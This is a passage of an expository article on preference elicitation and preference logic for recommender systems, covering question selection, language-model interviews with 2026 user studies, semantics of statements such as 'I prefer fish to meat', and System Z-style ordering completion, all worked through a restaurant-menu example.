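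Mistaken answers make a question less valuable, but the method still works. Suppose she gives the wrong answer one time in five. If u and v start out equally likely, an answer of A raises the probability of u to 80%, and A then has an expected value of 8.4. An answer of C raises the probability of v to 80%, and C then has an expected value of 7.4. The average is 7.9, so the question is worth 1.4 points instead of 3. Later answers can still correct a mistake, because neither function has been ruled out.

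These calculations consider only the next question. A question that seems useless now might make the one after it more valuable, but Viappiani says that planning a series of questions is impractical except in trivial cases. He and Boutilier found a shortcut for questions that ask people to choose from a short list. The best list to ask about is closely related to the best list to recommend, which is one likely to include something good whatever the person's tastes. In the example with equal probabilities, that list is A and C. A diner who chooses her favourite from it gets 9.5 points on average, and her choice also reveals which function is right.

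Some newer methods judge a question by how much it would help predict specific answers. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (Wang, Wu and Zeevi, 2026) describes a program that treats each user as resembling one of a fixed set of invented people, or personas. A language model estimates in advance how each persona would answer every question. After each answer from the user, the program gives more weight to the personas likely to have given it. The program then picks the question that should leave the least uncertainty about the answers it is meant to predict.

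The same calculation can also produce a fixed questionnaire for everyone. Wang and colleagues say that a fixed questionnaire typically yields less information per question, but may work better if the model of users is wrong. An adaptive program uses its model to choose every question, so a wrong model can lead it to ask about the wrong things for the whole conversation.

*VISTA* (2026) describes a method that also decides when to stop asking questions. It stops when the most informative question left is less than a set fraction as informative as the best question at the start. Users whose answers quickly make the rest predictable therefore get fewer questions.

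### Language models as interviewers

The methods above need a list of possible questions and a model of how answers relate to preferences. A language model can instead write its own questions and interpret free-text answers. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, called this generative active task elicitation. They had GPT-4 interview people for five minutes about one of three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which e-mail addresses a website should accept. Depending on the group, GPT-4 asked people to judge examples it had made up, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open-ended ones. It then predicted each person's answers to new cases.

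The study had 388 participants, with 20 to 30 for each combination of method and subject. Some wrote a short description of their preferences instead of being interviewed. The interviews gave better predictions than these descriptions in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 when the measure also rewarded learning quickly. The advantage was statistically significant for some methods on articles and e-mail addresses, but not on the moral question. Participants generally found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing, and less demanding when they only had to judge examples or answer yes or no.

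For e-mail addresses, predictions based on the written descriptions were slightly worse than predictions made with no information about the person. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". Seeing an example revealed an exception the participant hadn't thought of when stating the rule, much as a critique can.

More recent systems give the language model more structure. In *PrefDisco* (2025), a test of how well models adapt to individuals, the model decides at each turn whether to ask about another attribute or answer the user's request. Each attribute has a weight and a preferred value, which can change with the situation. For example, someone who usually wants technical detail may prefer plain language in a medical emergency. In *GUIDE* (Tiwari, 2026), a language model conducts the conversation while a Bayesian procedure chooses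 the questions. In tests with simulated investors, this system made better investment recommendations after the first few questions than earlier methods or a language model alone. This result may not carry over to real investors, because Li and colleagues found that simulated people answered much like real ones about articles and e-mail addresses but not about morality.

Two 2026 studies with real people found that adaptive interviews predicted their answers no better than fixed questions did. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 317 homeowners about windows and doors. Of these, 139 talked to an AI interviewer that asked follow-up questions, 154 recorded answers to fixed questions, and 24 talked to professional moderators. The homeowners spoke for an average of 8.1 minutes with the AI, 4.3 with the fixed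 questions and 11.3 with a moderator. Those who talked to the AI enjoyed the study about as much as those who answered fixed questions. An interview cost about $33 with either automated method and $163 with a moderator.

The researchers then gave another language model each person's answers from the automated interviews and asked it to predict how that person would rate some advertisements. Its accuracy was 0.743 with the adaptive interviews and 0.742 with the fixed questions, where 1 is perfect. Both figures mean an average error of about one point on a five-point rating scale. The model also predicted how people would rank three marketing claims, and it put about two of the three pairs in the right order with either kind of interview. Guessing would get 1.5 pairs right on average, and the model got about 1.9 right from demographic and household details alone.

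For the same budget, the adaptive interviews turned up 238 distinct customer needs, compared with 188 from the fixed questions and 109 from the human interviews. Adaptive interviews may therefore be more useful for discovering which attributes matter than for ranking the outcomes.

Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, tested a longer interview. In a session of about an hour, a language model asked 46 adults ten questions about their lives and personalities, then three to five more based on their answers. The participants then answered 25 questions about dilemmas in which values conflict, and GPT-5 tried to predict their answers. Its accuracy was 40.0% with the full interview and 39.2% with no information about the person. Always choosing the most common answer among the other participants was correct 40.7% of the time. For the 26 people who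 also answered four fixed follow-up questions, GPT-5's accuracy was 40.2% with the adaptive follow-ups and 39.4% with the fixed ones.

A better predictor probably couldn't have fixed most of the errors. Su and colleagues had a different language model read the transcripts, and for 85% of the wrong predictions it examined, it found no evidence favoring the person's actual choice over the alternatives. No human checked these judgments, but a second model agreed with 91% of them. Adding the follow-up questions to the interviews raised the share of correctly identified personality types from 33% to 54%, but knowing someone's general character didn't reveal what they would do in a particular dilemma.

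These results are compatible with the better ones from 2023. Li and colleagues had the model ask about the task it would later predict, whereas the homeowners' interviews didn't cover the advertisements and the one-hour interviews didn't cover the dilemmas. Deng and colleagues also found that the model predicted a person's ratings better after seeing that person's response to a similar advertisement. A restaurant program would therefore probably learn more by asking a diner to choose between two menus than by asking about her relationship with food. It isn't clear how closely the questions must match the task, though. The fixed follow-ups in the one-hour study asked about things such as a forced compromise or a broken rule, and still didn't improve the predictions.

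Questions can also change how people respond to the recommendation that follows. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday planning tasks, such as choosing a smart lock and having it installed by a deadline. For half of them, an AI assistant first asked two questions about their preferences, each with two possible answers. Few people found answering these much extra effort. Those who were asked rated their satisfaction with the assistant at 5.3 out of 7, compared with 4.9 for the others, and they asked for a change because of their preferences in 11% of cases, compared with 19%. This suggests that the questions helped the assistant make recommendations that suited them.

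They also spent less time reading the plans, an average of 55 seconds compared with 81. Two of the three plans that each person saw broke a stated requirement, for example by scheduling the installation after the deadline. People who had answered questions accepted 52% of these faulty plans unchanged, compared with 39% for the others. They accepted 60% when the fault was in a part of the plan that the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it was elsewhere. The experiment can't separate the effect of answering questions from that of receiving a plan that matched the answers, because everyone who answered questions also received such a plan. Either way, a program that asks questions first and relies on critiques to catch its remaining mistakes may receive fewer critiques.

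## What "I prefer fish to meat" says about whole menus

When a diner says "I prefer fish to meat", a program has to work out which menus she is comparing. Four of the eight menus include fish and four include meat, so she has compared two groups of menus, while a preference relation compares one menu with another. Logicians call the step from single outcomes to groups of outcomes the lifting problem. Doyle and Wellman (1994), in *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives*, explain that AI researchers need to take this step because expressing general patterns of preference requires a language that refers directly to classes of outcomes. A preference semantics is a rule for interpreting such a language, and here it specifies which comparisons between whole menus the diner has made.

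### Menus that fit both descriptions

Sometimes the two groups overlap. In an example from Kaci, someone prefers fish to red wine. Two menus include both, so if every fish menu had to be better than every red wine menu, each of those two would have to be better than itself.

Halldén and von Wright's solution is to read "p over q" as "p without q over q without p". Logicians call this rule conjunctive expansion and write it as a preference for p ∧ ¬q over q ∧ ¬p, where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Fish without red wine is fish with white, and red wine without fish is red wine with meat, so "I'd rather have fish than red wine" compares the two menus that have fish and white wine with the two that have meat and red wine. It leaves out the menus that have both fish and red wine and those that have neither.

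The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that von Wright justified this by asking which changes a person would prefer. Suppose the diner prefers fish to red wine. If she is about to get both, she would rather lose the wine than the fish. If she is about to get neither, she would rather gain the fish than the wine. If she has only the fish, she would rather keep it than exchange it for the wine, and if she has only the wine, she would rather exchange it for the fish. Each time, she is choosing between fish without red wine and red wine without fish.

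The rule fails when one description includes the other. *From Preference Logics to Preference Languages, and Back* (Bienvenu, Lang and Wilson, 2010) repeats an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which someone prefers working hard and earning a lot of money to working hard. Expansion would turn the preferred option into working hard, earning a lot and not working hard, which is impossible. Hansson's solution is to negate the other description only when the result is possible. The statement then compares working hard for a lot of money with working hard without it, which is presumably what the person meant.

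Van Benthem and colleagues don't accept expansion as a general law. Suppose fish with red wine were the only menu. Without expansion, a preference for fish over red wine would be false, because the menu isn't better than itself. With expansion, it would be true by default, because no menu has one without the other. They cite an earlier critic, Jennings, who concluded that expansion is a principle of choice, not of preference. This distinction matters little for a program that only helps people choose, but it is a good reason to make the expansion visible. Bienvenu and colleagues' logic does this by comparing p with q exactly as written, so whoever records the statement has to add "without q" and "without p".

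### Five readings of one sentence

No menu has both fish and meat, so "I prefer fish to meat" doesn't have this problem. It could still cover from one to all 16 pairs of a fish menu and a meat menu. Kaci compares five semantics from the literature. In the table, f is a fish menu, m is a meat menu, ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is some", and ≻ means "is strictly preferred to". The last column shows how many of the 40,320 strict rankings of the eight menus fit each reading.

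| Reading | What it requires | In symbols | Rankings that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Every fish menu beats every meat menu | ∀f ∀m: f ≻ m | 576 |
| Ceteris paribus | Every fish menu beats the meat menu with the same wine and dessert | ∀f ∀m: f ≻ m if the rest is the same | 2,520 |
| Optimistic | Some fish menu beats every meat menu | ∃f ∀m: f ≻ m | 20,160 |
| Pessimistic | Some meat menu is worse than every fish menu | ∃m ∀f: f ≻ m | 20,160 |
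| Opportunistic | Some fish menu beats some meat menu | ∃f ∃m: f ≻ m | 39,744 |

If the ordering is complete, a program can check four of these readings by looking only at the best and worst menu in each group. The strong reading requires the worst fish menu to beat the best meat menu. The optimistic reading compares the best of each group, and the pessimistic reading compares the worst. The opportunistic reading requires only the best fish menu to beat the worst meat menu, so it fails only if all four meat menus rank above all four fish menus.

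In a strict ranking, the optimistic reading requires only that the top menu has fish, which suits a diner picturing her favourite meal. The pessimistic reading requires only that the bottom menu has meat, which suits one thinking about the meal she most wants to avoid. The strong reading suits a diner who dislikes meat so much that no wine or dessert could make up for it.

The ceteris paribus reading comes from a principle that von Wright called amplification. If the diner prefers fish to meat, she must prefer it whether the wine is white or red and whether the dessert is cake or ice cream. This gives four pairs of menus that differ only in the dish. Each pair rules out half of the remaining rankings, reducing their number from 40,320 to 2,520.

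Kaci points out that the strong reading implies the other four. For complete orderings, the ceteris paribus reading also implies the optimistic and pessimistic ones. The best meat menu is worse than the fish menu with the same wine and dessert, so that fish menu beats every meat menu. Likewise, the meat counterpart of the worst fish menu is worse than every fish menu. This holds only if every menu has a counterpart and every pair of menus is comparable. If the diner has compared only the four matching pairs, no fish menu yet beats all four meat menus.

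The optimistic and pessimistic readings each imply the opportunistic one, but not each other. For example, a ranking with fish at both the top and the bottom fits the optimistic reading but not the pessimistic one. A more recent proposal by Shi and Sun (2021), described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, combines these two readings. Every fish menu must be at least as good as some meat menu, and for every meat menu, some fish menu must be at least as good. In a strict ranking, this puts a fish menu first and a meat menu last, which leaves 11,520 possible rankings.

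### When two statements collide

Suppose the diner also says "I prefer white wine to red". On the strong reading, no ranking satisfies both of her statements. The first requires every fish menu to beat every meat menu, so fish with red wine beats meat with white. The second requires every white wine menu to beat every red wine menu, so meat with white wine beats fish with red. Most people would see nothing wrong with the two statements, and Kaci reports that other researchers have criticised the strong reading for this reason.

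The ceteris paribus reading avoids the contradiction because neither statement applies to two menus that differ in both dish and wine, such as fish with red wine and meat with white wine.

The diner's two ordinary preferences still imply a third when combined. If the dessert stays the same, fish with white wine beats meat with white wine, which beats meat with red wine. Fish with white wine therefore beats meat with red. By von Wright's expansion, this means the diner prefers fish to red wine, the odd-sounding preference that caused the overlap problem.

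The drawback is that the program still can't rank fish with red wine against meat with white, even if the diner cares much more about the dish than the wine. Patel allows a single set of preferences to mix all five semantics, so a program can read different statements in different ways. If the diner means "fish over meat" strongly, but "white over red" and "cake over ice cream" only with other things equal, only four of the earlier 48 rankings remain.

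Other readings fall in between. Van Benthem and colleagues attach to each preference a list of what has to stay the same, and Bienvenu and colleagues use such lists to express several AI preference languages in one logic. An empty list gives the strong reading, and a list of every other attribute gives the ceteris paribus one. If only the dessert has to match, fish with red wine and cake beats meat with white wine and cake, just as it would if she had said the dish matters more to her than the wine. The program could find out which list she has in mind by asking a follow-up question such as "even if the wine is worse?"

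### What has to be equal

Hansson began a 1996 paper by observing that most preferences people express or act on seem to be of the ceteris paribus, or "other things being equal", type. *CP-nets*, a 2004 paper by Boutilier and colleagues, quotes this remark. But the phrase is imprecise, and logicians have defined it in several ways.

Von Wright treats two outcomes as otherwise equal if they agree on everything the preference statement doesn't mention, so the statement's meaning depends on its wording. In an example adapted from a counterexample of Patel's, a program records the diner's preference for "fish" as a preference for "fish, and either fish or white wine". The two descriptions fit exactly the same menus. But the longer one mentions wine, so the two menus being compared no longer need to have the same wine, and the statement now ranks fish with red wine above meat with white. No diner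 would phrase it this way, but a program that translates free text into logic could easily produce such a redundant phrase.

A 1991 definition by Doyle, Shoham and Wellman solves that problem, as Bienvenu and colleagues explain. The definition holds an attribute constant if changing that attribute never affects whether an outcome fits the description. Changing the wine never affects whether a menu fits "fish, and either fish or white wine", so the wine has to stay the same however the preference is worded.

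Doyle and Wellman later proposed a more general approach, which divides outcomes into classes and compares only outcomes in the same class. Van Benthem and colleagues illustrate it with someone who prefers a raincoat to an umbrella, whether or not they are wearing boots. This person would still rather have an umbrella and boots than a raincoat and no boots. That is consistent with preferring the raincoat, because the two outcomes belong to different classes, "boots" and "no boots".

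All these definitions have trouble when no two outcomes match exactly. Suppose the restaurant serves only white wine with fish and only red wine with meat. No fish menu has the same wine as any meat menu, so there is nothing to compare under von Wright's reading. Both "I prefer fish to meat" and "I prefer meat to fish" would then be true of every diner.

Hansson's *What is ceteris paribus preference?* (1996) offers a way around this by deriving preferences between partly described states from preferences between complete alternatives. A "representation function" selects which pairs of complete alternatives count, and Hansson suggests basing it on similarity. According to Bienvenu and colleagues, the pairs that count are then those that are as similar as possible, whether or not they match exactly. In the restaurant with fixed pairings, we would compare fish with white wine and cake to meat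 with red wine and cake, and the two ice cream menus to each other. "I prefer fish to meat" then makes a real claim again, but the claim is partly about wine because the menus being compared also differ in wine.

Similarity is easy to judge here because the menus have only three attributes. With flights, someone would have to decide whether a two-hour difference in departure time is larger or smaller than a change of airport. Hansson's account covers more cases than von Wright's, but it needs these judgments about similarity, which the person's statement doesn't supply.

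### Rules with exceptions

People often qualify a general preference. A diner might prefer fish to meat, but prefer meat when she drinks red wine. Kaci uses this example to show a weakness of both the strong and the ceteris paribus readings. Under either reading, the general statement ranks fish with red wine above meat with red wine, and the exception reverses that order. Holding the dessert constant doesn't remove the conflict, because both statements still rank the same pair of menus.

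The optimistic and pessimistic readings can satisfy both statements. Leaving dessert aside, Kaci gives an ordering that fits each:

| Reading | Best | Middle (tied) | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Fish with white | Meat with white, meat with red | Fish with red |
| Pessimistic | Meat with red | Fish with white, fish with red | Meat with white |

In the optimistic ordering, fish with white wine ranks above both meat menus, which is enough to satisfy "fish over meat". With red wine, meat ranks above fish, as the exception requires. In the pessimistic ordering, meat with white wine ranks below both fish menus, and meat with red wine again ranks above fish with red wine.

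With only these four menus, either reading guarantees that fish beats meat with white wine and meat beats fish with red, which is probably what the diner meant. Once dessert is included again, the guarantee is weaker, because these readings require so little that they allow exceptions. The optimistic reading requires only that a fish menu with white wine come first, and the one with cake could satisfy that alone. Fish with white wine and ice cream could still rank below meat with white wine and ice cream.

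An alternative keeps the ceteris paribus reading but lets exceptions override it. *Qualitative Decision Theory* (Tan and Pearl, 1994) gives a more specific desire priority over a general one. In the procedure Kaci describes for preferences like the diner's, the program applies the most specific statement first, so it ranks meat above fish with red wine. It then applies the general statement wherever this doesn't cause a contradiction, so it ranks fish above meat with white wine but rejects the same ranking with red. This settles all four pairs of menus that differ only in the dish, as the diner would expect.

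Van Benthem and colleagues reach the same result by reading the general statement as "all else being normal" instead of "all else being equal". Their example is someone who prefers red wine to white unless they are having fish. Fish is the abnormal case, so the general preference doesn't apply to it. For the diner who prefers fish, red wine is the abnormal case. Her general statement means that she prefers fish to meat when the wine isn't red, and her exception covers the menus with red wine. If she had only hinted at an exception, for example by saying "normally I prefer fish", this reading would not determine her preference between fish and meat when the wine is red.

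Kaci notes that both repairs need extra information, either about which statement is more specific or about which situations are normal. Van Benthem and colleagues acknowledge that their logic leaves the modeller to supply the normal conditions. Specificity is easier to establish when one statement applies to all menus and the other only to those with red wine. But suppose the diner says she prefers meat to fish with red wine, and fish to meat with cake. The statements conflict over menus with both red wine and cake. Neither statement is more specific, so a program would have to ask her whether she prefers meat or fish on those menus.

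Letting exceptions win also gives up an advantage of the ceteris paribus reading. Lang observes in *Logical representation of preference & nonmonotonic reasoning* that conclusions from ceteris paribus statements remain valid when a person adds more statements, which isn't true of most of the other languages Lang surveys. If exceptions win, a program given only "fish over meat" concludes that fish with red wine beats meat with red wine, and has to withdraw that conclusion when she mentions the exception. People revise their conclusions this way too, but any recommendation that relied on the old conclusion may have to change.

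### Inferring new preferences

A recommender system may need to infer a person's unstated preferences from the ones she has stated. Kaci tested the five semantics against nine postulates, which are rules about what should follow from a preference. Patel later gave a proof or a counterexample for each result. The table shows seven of the nine postulates.

| Postulate | Strong | Ceteris paribus | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Opportunistic |
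|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence: "p over q" rules out "q over p" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Left composition: "p over r" and "q over r" give "p or q over r" | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Right composition: "p over q" and "p over r" give "p over q or r" | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Left decomposition: "p or q over r" gives "p over r" and "q over r" | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Right decomposition: "p over q or r" gives "p over q" and "p over r" | No | No | Yes | No | No |
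| Left weakening: "p over q" gives "a special case of p over q" | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Right weakening: "p over q" gives "p over a special case of q" | No | No | Yes | No | No |

The opportunistic reading fails coherence, a minimal requirement for a preference. Under this reading, 39,168 of the 40,320 strict rankings of the eight menus satisfy both "fish over meat" and "meat over fish", so a program could learn almost nothing from either statement. Kaci still sees some use for the reading, and cites a case in which it produces an ordering when the other four readings don't.

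The optimistic and pessimistic readings support opposite inferences. Suppose the restaurant adds a vegetarian dish, and the diner says she prefers fish or the vegetarian dish to meat. On the pessimistic reading, some meat menu is worse than every fish menu and every vegetarian menu, so she prefers each of the two dishes to meat. On the optimistic reading, one fish menu that is better than every meat menu makes her statement true, even if every vegetarian menu ranks below every meat menu.

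If she says instead that she prefers fish to either meat or the vegetarian dish, the optimistic reading is more useful. On that reading, some fish menu beats every meat or vegetarian menu, so she prefers fish to both meat and the vegetarian dish. On the pessimistic reading, her statement could be true just because one vegetarian menu is terrible, so we couldn't infer that she prefers fish to meat.

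The strong reading is the most demanding, yet it fails every test of decomposition because of von Wright's expansion. Suppose the diner prefers "fish or white wine" to cake. After expansion, the only cake menu in the comparison is meat with red wine and cake, because it has neither fish nor white wine. To infer that she prefers fish to cake, the program would also need her ranking of meat with white wine and cake, which the expanded comparison leaves out. When the descriptions can't overlap, as with three different dishes, this problem doesn't arise, and the strong reading supports every inference in the table.

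The ceteris paribus reading fails all six tests of composition, decomposition and weakening. It can fail left composition, for example, if the diner prefers fish to cake and white wine to cake, other things being equal, but dislikes fish and white wine together. She would give up the cake to get fish with her red wine, or white wine with her meat. But she might still rank meat with red wine and cake above fish with white wine and ice cream. If so, she doesn't prefer "fish or white wine" to cake, because that group includes the combination she dislikes.

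Again, some of these failures disappear when all the descriptions concern one attribute. If she prefers fish to meat, other things being equal, a program can infer that she prefers salmon to meat. But it can't infer that she prefers fish with red wine to meat. Because that preference specifies a wine, the two meals no longer need to have the same wine, and she would have to prefer fish with red wine even to meat with white. A recommender that uses the ceteris paribus reading can therefore safely make a preference more specific within one attribute, but not by adding a second attribute.

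Kaci suggests choosing a semantics by the postulates one wants it to satisfy. This makes sense for designing a formal language but is risky for interpreting what a customer said. Under the pessimistic reading, for example, a program can infer that the diner prefers fish with red wine to meat, which may be false if she was thinking of her favourite meal. Kaci calls the strong and ceteris paribus readings the most natural of the five, but the postulates can't show which one people have in mind, so finding out takes experiments with people.

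## Completion by ranking outcomes as high or as low as possible

Many orderings usually still fit the diner's statements after a program has chosen a reading of them. Suppose she says she prefers fish with white wine to meat with red. Leaving dessert aside, she has ranked two of the four combinations but hasn't mentioned fish with red or meat with white. Under the minimal specificity principle, a program places every outcome as high as her statements allow, so the two unmentioned combinations join fish with white at the top, and only meat with red ranks lower. Under the maximal specificity principle, it places every outcome as low as her statements allow, so fish with white ranks first and the other three tie below it.

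The names come from possibility theory, which represents uncertainty by giving each possible state of the world a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (fully possible). Lower numbers rule out more, so they are more specific. *Bipolar possibilistic representations* (Benferhat, Dubois and colleagues, 2013; first presented in 2002) explains why the numbers should normally be as high as possible. Someone who knows only that a house costs between £200,000 and £300,000 should give every price in that range a 1, because a lower number would imply knowledge she doesn't have.

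"Specificity" also refers to an unrelated rule in this field, that a narrower statement overrides a broader one. Tan and Pearl apply this rule to desires. It settles a conflict between two statements, whereas the minimal and maximal specificity principles determine which ordering to use when several fit all the statements.

### System Z

The idea of ranking everything as high as possible came to preferences from default reasoning, the study of rules that normally hold but have exceptions. Judea Pearl's System Z (1990) ranks situations by how normal they are. Suppose the rules are that birds fly, penguins are birds, and penguins don't fly. A flying bird that isn't a penguin breaks none of these rules, so "birds fly" gets the lowest priority. Every penguin breaks at least one of them, so the two rules about penguins get higher priority. System Z then ranks each situation by the highest-priority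 rule it breaks, which makes each situation as normal as the rules allow. A flying bird that isn't a penguin is fully normal, a flightless penguin is less normal, and a flying penguin is the least normal of the three.

In System Z, "birds fly" means that the most normal flying bird is more normal than any bird that doesn't fly. Replacing "more normal" with "preferred" gives the optimistic reading of a diner's statement "I prefer fish to meat", which is that some fish menu is preferred to every meat menu. Boutilier's *Toward a Logic for Qualitative Decision Theory* (1994) uses one kind of conditional logic for both preferences and judgments of normality. Da Silva Neves and Kaci credit the pessimistic counterpart to 2002 work by Benferhat, Dubois, Kaci and Henri Prade.

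### Running the algorithm

Da Silva Neves and Kaci illustrate the method with three statements, each with a winning side and a losing side. They later compared computed orderings with those of 30 students.

| Statement | Winning side | Losing side |
|---|---|---|
| Fish over meat | The four fish menus | The four meat menus |
| Red wine with cake over white wine with ice cream | Fish-red-cake, meat-red-cake | Fish-white-ice cream, meat-white-ice cream |
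| Fish with white wine over fish with red | Fish-white-cake, fish-white-ice cream | Fish-red-cake, fish-red-ice cream |

For the optimistic reading, the program fills classes of equally good menus from the top down:

1. Put every remaining menu that isn't on the losing side of any remaining statement into the next class.
2. If there is no such menu, stop, because no ordering fits the statements.
3. Drop every statement that has a menu from the new class on its winning side.
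4. Repeat until every menu has a class.

In the first round, only fish-white-cake is on no losing side, so it goes into the first class. It is on the winning side of the first and third statements, so the program drops both. Only the second statement is left, and its losing side is the two menus with white wine and ice cream, so the other five menus go into the second class. These include both menus with red wine and cake, so the program drops the second statement. The remaining two menus go into the third class.

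For the pessimistic reading, the program works from the bottom up and swaps the roles of the winning and losing sides. Meat-white-cake, meat-white-ice cream and meat-red-ice cream are on no winning side, so they form the bottom class. The program then drops the first two statements, because each has a losing menu in that class. The only statement left is fish with white over fish with red. The two menus with fish and white wine are on its winning side, so the other three remaining menus form the middle class and these two form the top class.

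| Class | Optimistic reading, as high as possible | Pessimistic reading, as low as possible |
|---|---|---|
| First | Fish-white-cake | Fish-white-cake, fish-white-ice cream |
| Second | Fish-red-cake, fish-red-ice cream, meat-white-cake, meat-red-cake, meat-red-ice cream | Fish-red-cake, fish-red-ice cream, meat-red-cake |
| Third | Fish-white-ice cream, meat-white-ice cream | Every meat menu except meat-red-cake |

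Fish-white-ice cream is in the bottom class of one ordering and the top class of the other, although the diner made the same three statements in both cases. The choice of reading partly explains this. On the optimistic reading, some menu with red wine and cake has to rank above both menus with white wine and ice cream, so fish-white-ice cream can never come first. On the pessimistic reading, only one of the menus with white wine and ice cream has to rank below both menus with red wine and cake, and meat-white-ice cream can be that menu. But the optimistic reading doesn't require fish-white-ice cream to come last. It also allows an ordering with fish-white-cake first, fish-red-cake second, fish-white-ice cream third and the other five menus tied below them. The principle puts fish-white-ice cream last by moving up the menus that the second statement doesn't mention.

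The same procedure can give a narrower statement priority without first checking which statement is narrower, as System Z does with penguins. Kaci gives three statements: fish over meat, meat over fish if the wine is red, and cake over ice cream if the wine is white. They carry no weights, but Kaci judges the second more important than the other two, which are equally important. The optimistic procedure gives the same priorities. It places fish-white-cake first and drops the first and third statements, then places five more menus. The two menus that combine fish and red wine come last because they violate the second statement, which is an exception to the first.

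### One reading, two orderings

Holding the reading fixed isolates the principle's contribution. On the ceteris paribus reading, the three statements from the first table give eight comparisons between whole menus. "Fish over meat" gives four. The second statement mentions wine and dessert, so only the dish has to be the same in both menus, which puts fish-red-cake above fish-white-ice cream and meat-red-cake above meat-white-ice cream. The third gives two more, one for each dessert. By transitivity, the eight comparisons order 17 of the 28 pairs of menus, and 63 strict rankings are consistent with them.

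Either principle can complete this partial order. To rank menus as high as possible, the program repeatedly takes all remaining menus that no other remaining menu beats and places them in the next rank from the top. To rank menus as low as possible, it repeatedly takes all remaining menus that beat no other remaining menu and places them in the next rank from the bottom. Da Silva Neves and Kaci call these gravitation towards the ideal and gravitation towards the worst.

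| Class | As high as possible | As low as possible |
|---|---|---|
| First | Fish-white-cake | Fish-white-cake |
| Second | Fish-red-cake, meat-white-cake | Fish-red-cake |
| Third | Fish-white-ice cream, meat-red-cake | Fish-white-ice cream |
| Fourth | Fish-red-ice cream, meat-white-ice cream | Fish-red-ice cream, meat-red-cake |
| Fifth | Meat-red-ice cream | Every meat menu except meat-red-cake |

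Meat-white-cake is in the second class on the left and the last class on the right. Her statements compare it only with fish-white-cake, which she prefers. Because no other outcome has to be above it and none has to be below it, it can go as high as the second class or as low as the last. If the kitchen runs out of fish-white-cake and fish-red-cake, a program that uses the first principle will bring her meat-white-cake, and one that uses the second will bring fish-white-ice cream.

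The two orderings must agree on the 17 pairs whose order follows from her statements. They also agree on one of the 11 open pairs, placing meat-red-cake above meat-red-ice cream. On seven open pairs, one ordering has a tie where the other has a strict preference. On the remaining three, all of which involve meat-white-cake, the two orderings have opposite preferences. If a recommender showed her only one of these orderings, she would have no way to tell its judgments on the open pairs from her own.

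A more cautious program could accept only what holds in every ordering that fits the stated preferences. Benferhat, Lagrue and Papini (2012), in *A possibilistic handling of partially ordered information*, take this approach to beliefs whose priorities are only partly ordered. They accept a conclusion if it follows under every complete ordering that fits those priorities. They prove that a program can reach the same conclusions from a single partial order, without listing all the complete ones. A similar policy for the diner would keep the 17 comparisons and leave 11 pairs unranked.

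### Why there is only one result

The optimistic steps give one ordering, even though 2,520 strict rankings, and many more with ties, fit the three statements on that reading. This is because any two orderings that fit can be combined into one that also fits, by numbering the classes in each from the top and giving each menu the better of its two numbers. In both orderings, the best menu on the winning side of a statement has a better number than the best menu on the losing side. If those numbers are 1 against 2 in the first ordering and 3 against 4 in the second, the combined numbers are 1 against 2, so the statement still holds.

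We can combine all the fitting orderings at once in the same way. The result gives each menu the best place it has in any of them, and only one ordering can do that for every menu. The argument for the pessimistic reading is the same, except that we number the classes from the bottom.

Da Silva Neves and Kaci also describe each result as the most compact ordering that fits, meaning the one with the fewest classes. On the optimistic reading, fish-white-ice cream can rank no higher than the third class, so any ordering that fits has at least three classes.

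Having the fewest classes doesn't single out the program's ordering, though. Putting fish-white-cake first, fish-red-cake second and the other six menus in a tie also takes three classes and fits all three statements, and it has more tied pairs (15 instead of 11). The program selects its ordering because of where it places each menu, so the case for that ordering depends on whether the absence of a statement against a menu should count in its favour.

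### Statements that drop out too early

An obvious defect of the optimistic ordering is that it ties fish-white-ice cream with meat-white-ice cream, although the diner prefers fish to meat and the menus differ only in the dish. Once fish-white-cake was in first place, a fish menu ranked above every meat menu, so the program dropped "fish over meat". Of the four pairs of menus that differ only in the dish, the ordering puts fish above meat in one and ties the other three.

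Default reasoning has the same difficulty, known as the drowning problem. If we add the rule that birds have wings, System Z doesn't let us conclude that penguins have wings. A flightless penguin already breaks the rule "birds fly", and breaking a second rule of the same priority doesn't make it any less normal.

A formula from possibilistic logic, the logical version of possibility theory, shows where the information disappears. Each statement has a weight between 0 and 1, and an outcome's value depends only on the heaviest statement it breaks:

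value of an outcome = 1 − the largest weight among the statements it breaks

A menu breaks a statement if it is on the losing side. A menu that breaks no statement has the value 1, and any other menu has the value 1 minus the weight of the heaviest statement it breaks. If the second statement has a weight of 2/3 and the other two have 1/3 each, fish-white-cake has the value 1, the five middle menus have 2/3, and the last two have 1/3. This is the same as the optimistic ordering. Meat-white-ice cream breaks two statements and fish-white-ice cream breaks only one, but both have the value 1/3 because both break the heaviest statement.

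Two refinements, which Kaci covers among the weighted languages, use information that the formula leaves out. The discrimin ordering sets aside the statements that both outcomes break and compares the outcomes on the rest. The lexicographical ordering counts how many statements each outcome breaks at the highest priority, and moves to the next priority if the counts are equal. Both orderings put fish-white-ice cream above meat-white-ice cream. A third approach, based on maximum entropy, adds up the penalties for all broken statements instead of keeping only the largest.

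These refinements don't fully solve the problem. Fish-red-cake still ties with meat-red-cake under the first two, because the fish menu breaks "fish with white over fish with red", the meat menu breaks "fish over meat", and both statements have the same priority. Counting also assumes that breaking two statements is worse than breaking one of equal priority, which the diner never said, and a single wish recorded as two statements would count twice.

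### Mixing readings

A program can avoid the unwanted ties in another way, by reading "fish over meat" ceteris paribus and leaving the other two statements optimistic. It now has four separate comparisons for the dish, and it drops each one only when the fish menu in that pair has a place. Filling classes from the top gives this ordering:

| Class | Menus |
|---|---|
| First | Fish-white-cake |
| Second | Fish-red-cake, fish-red-ice cream, meat-white-cake |
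| Third | Fish-white-ice cream, meat-red-cake, meat-red-ice cream |
| Fourth | Meat-white-ice cream |

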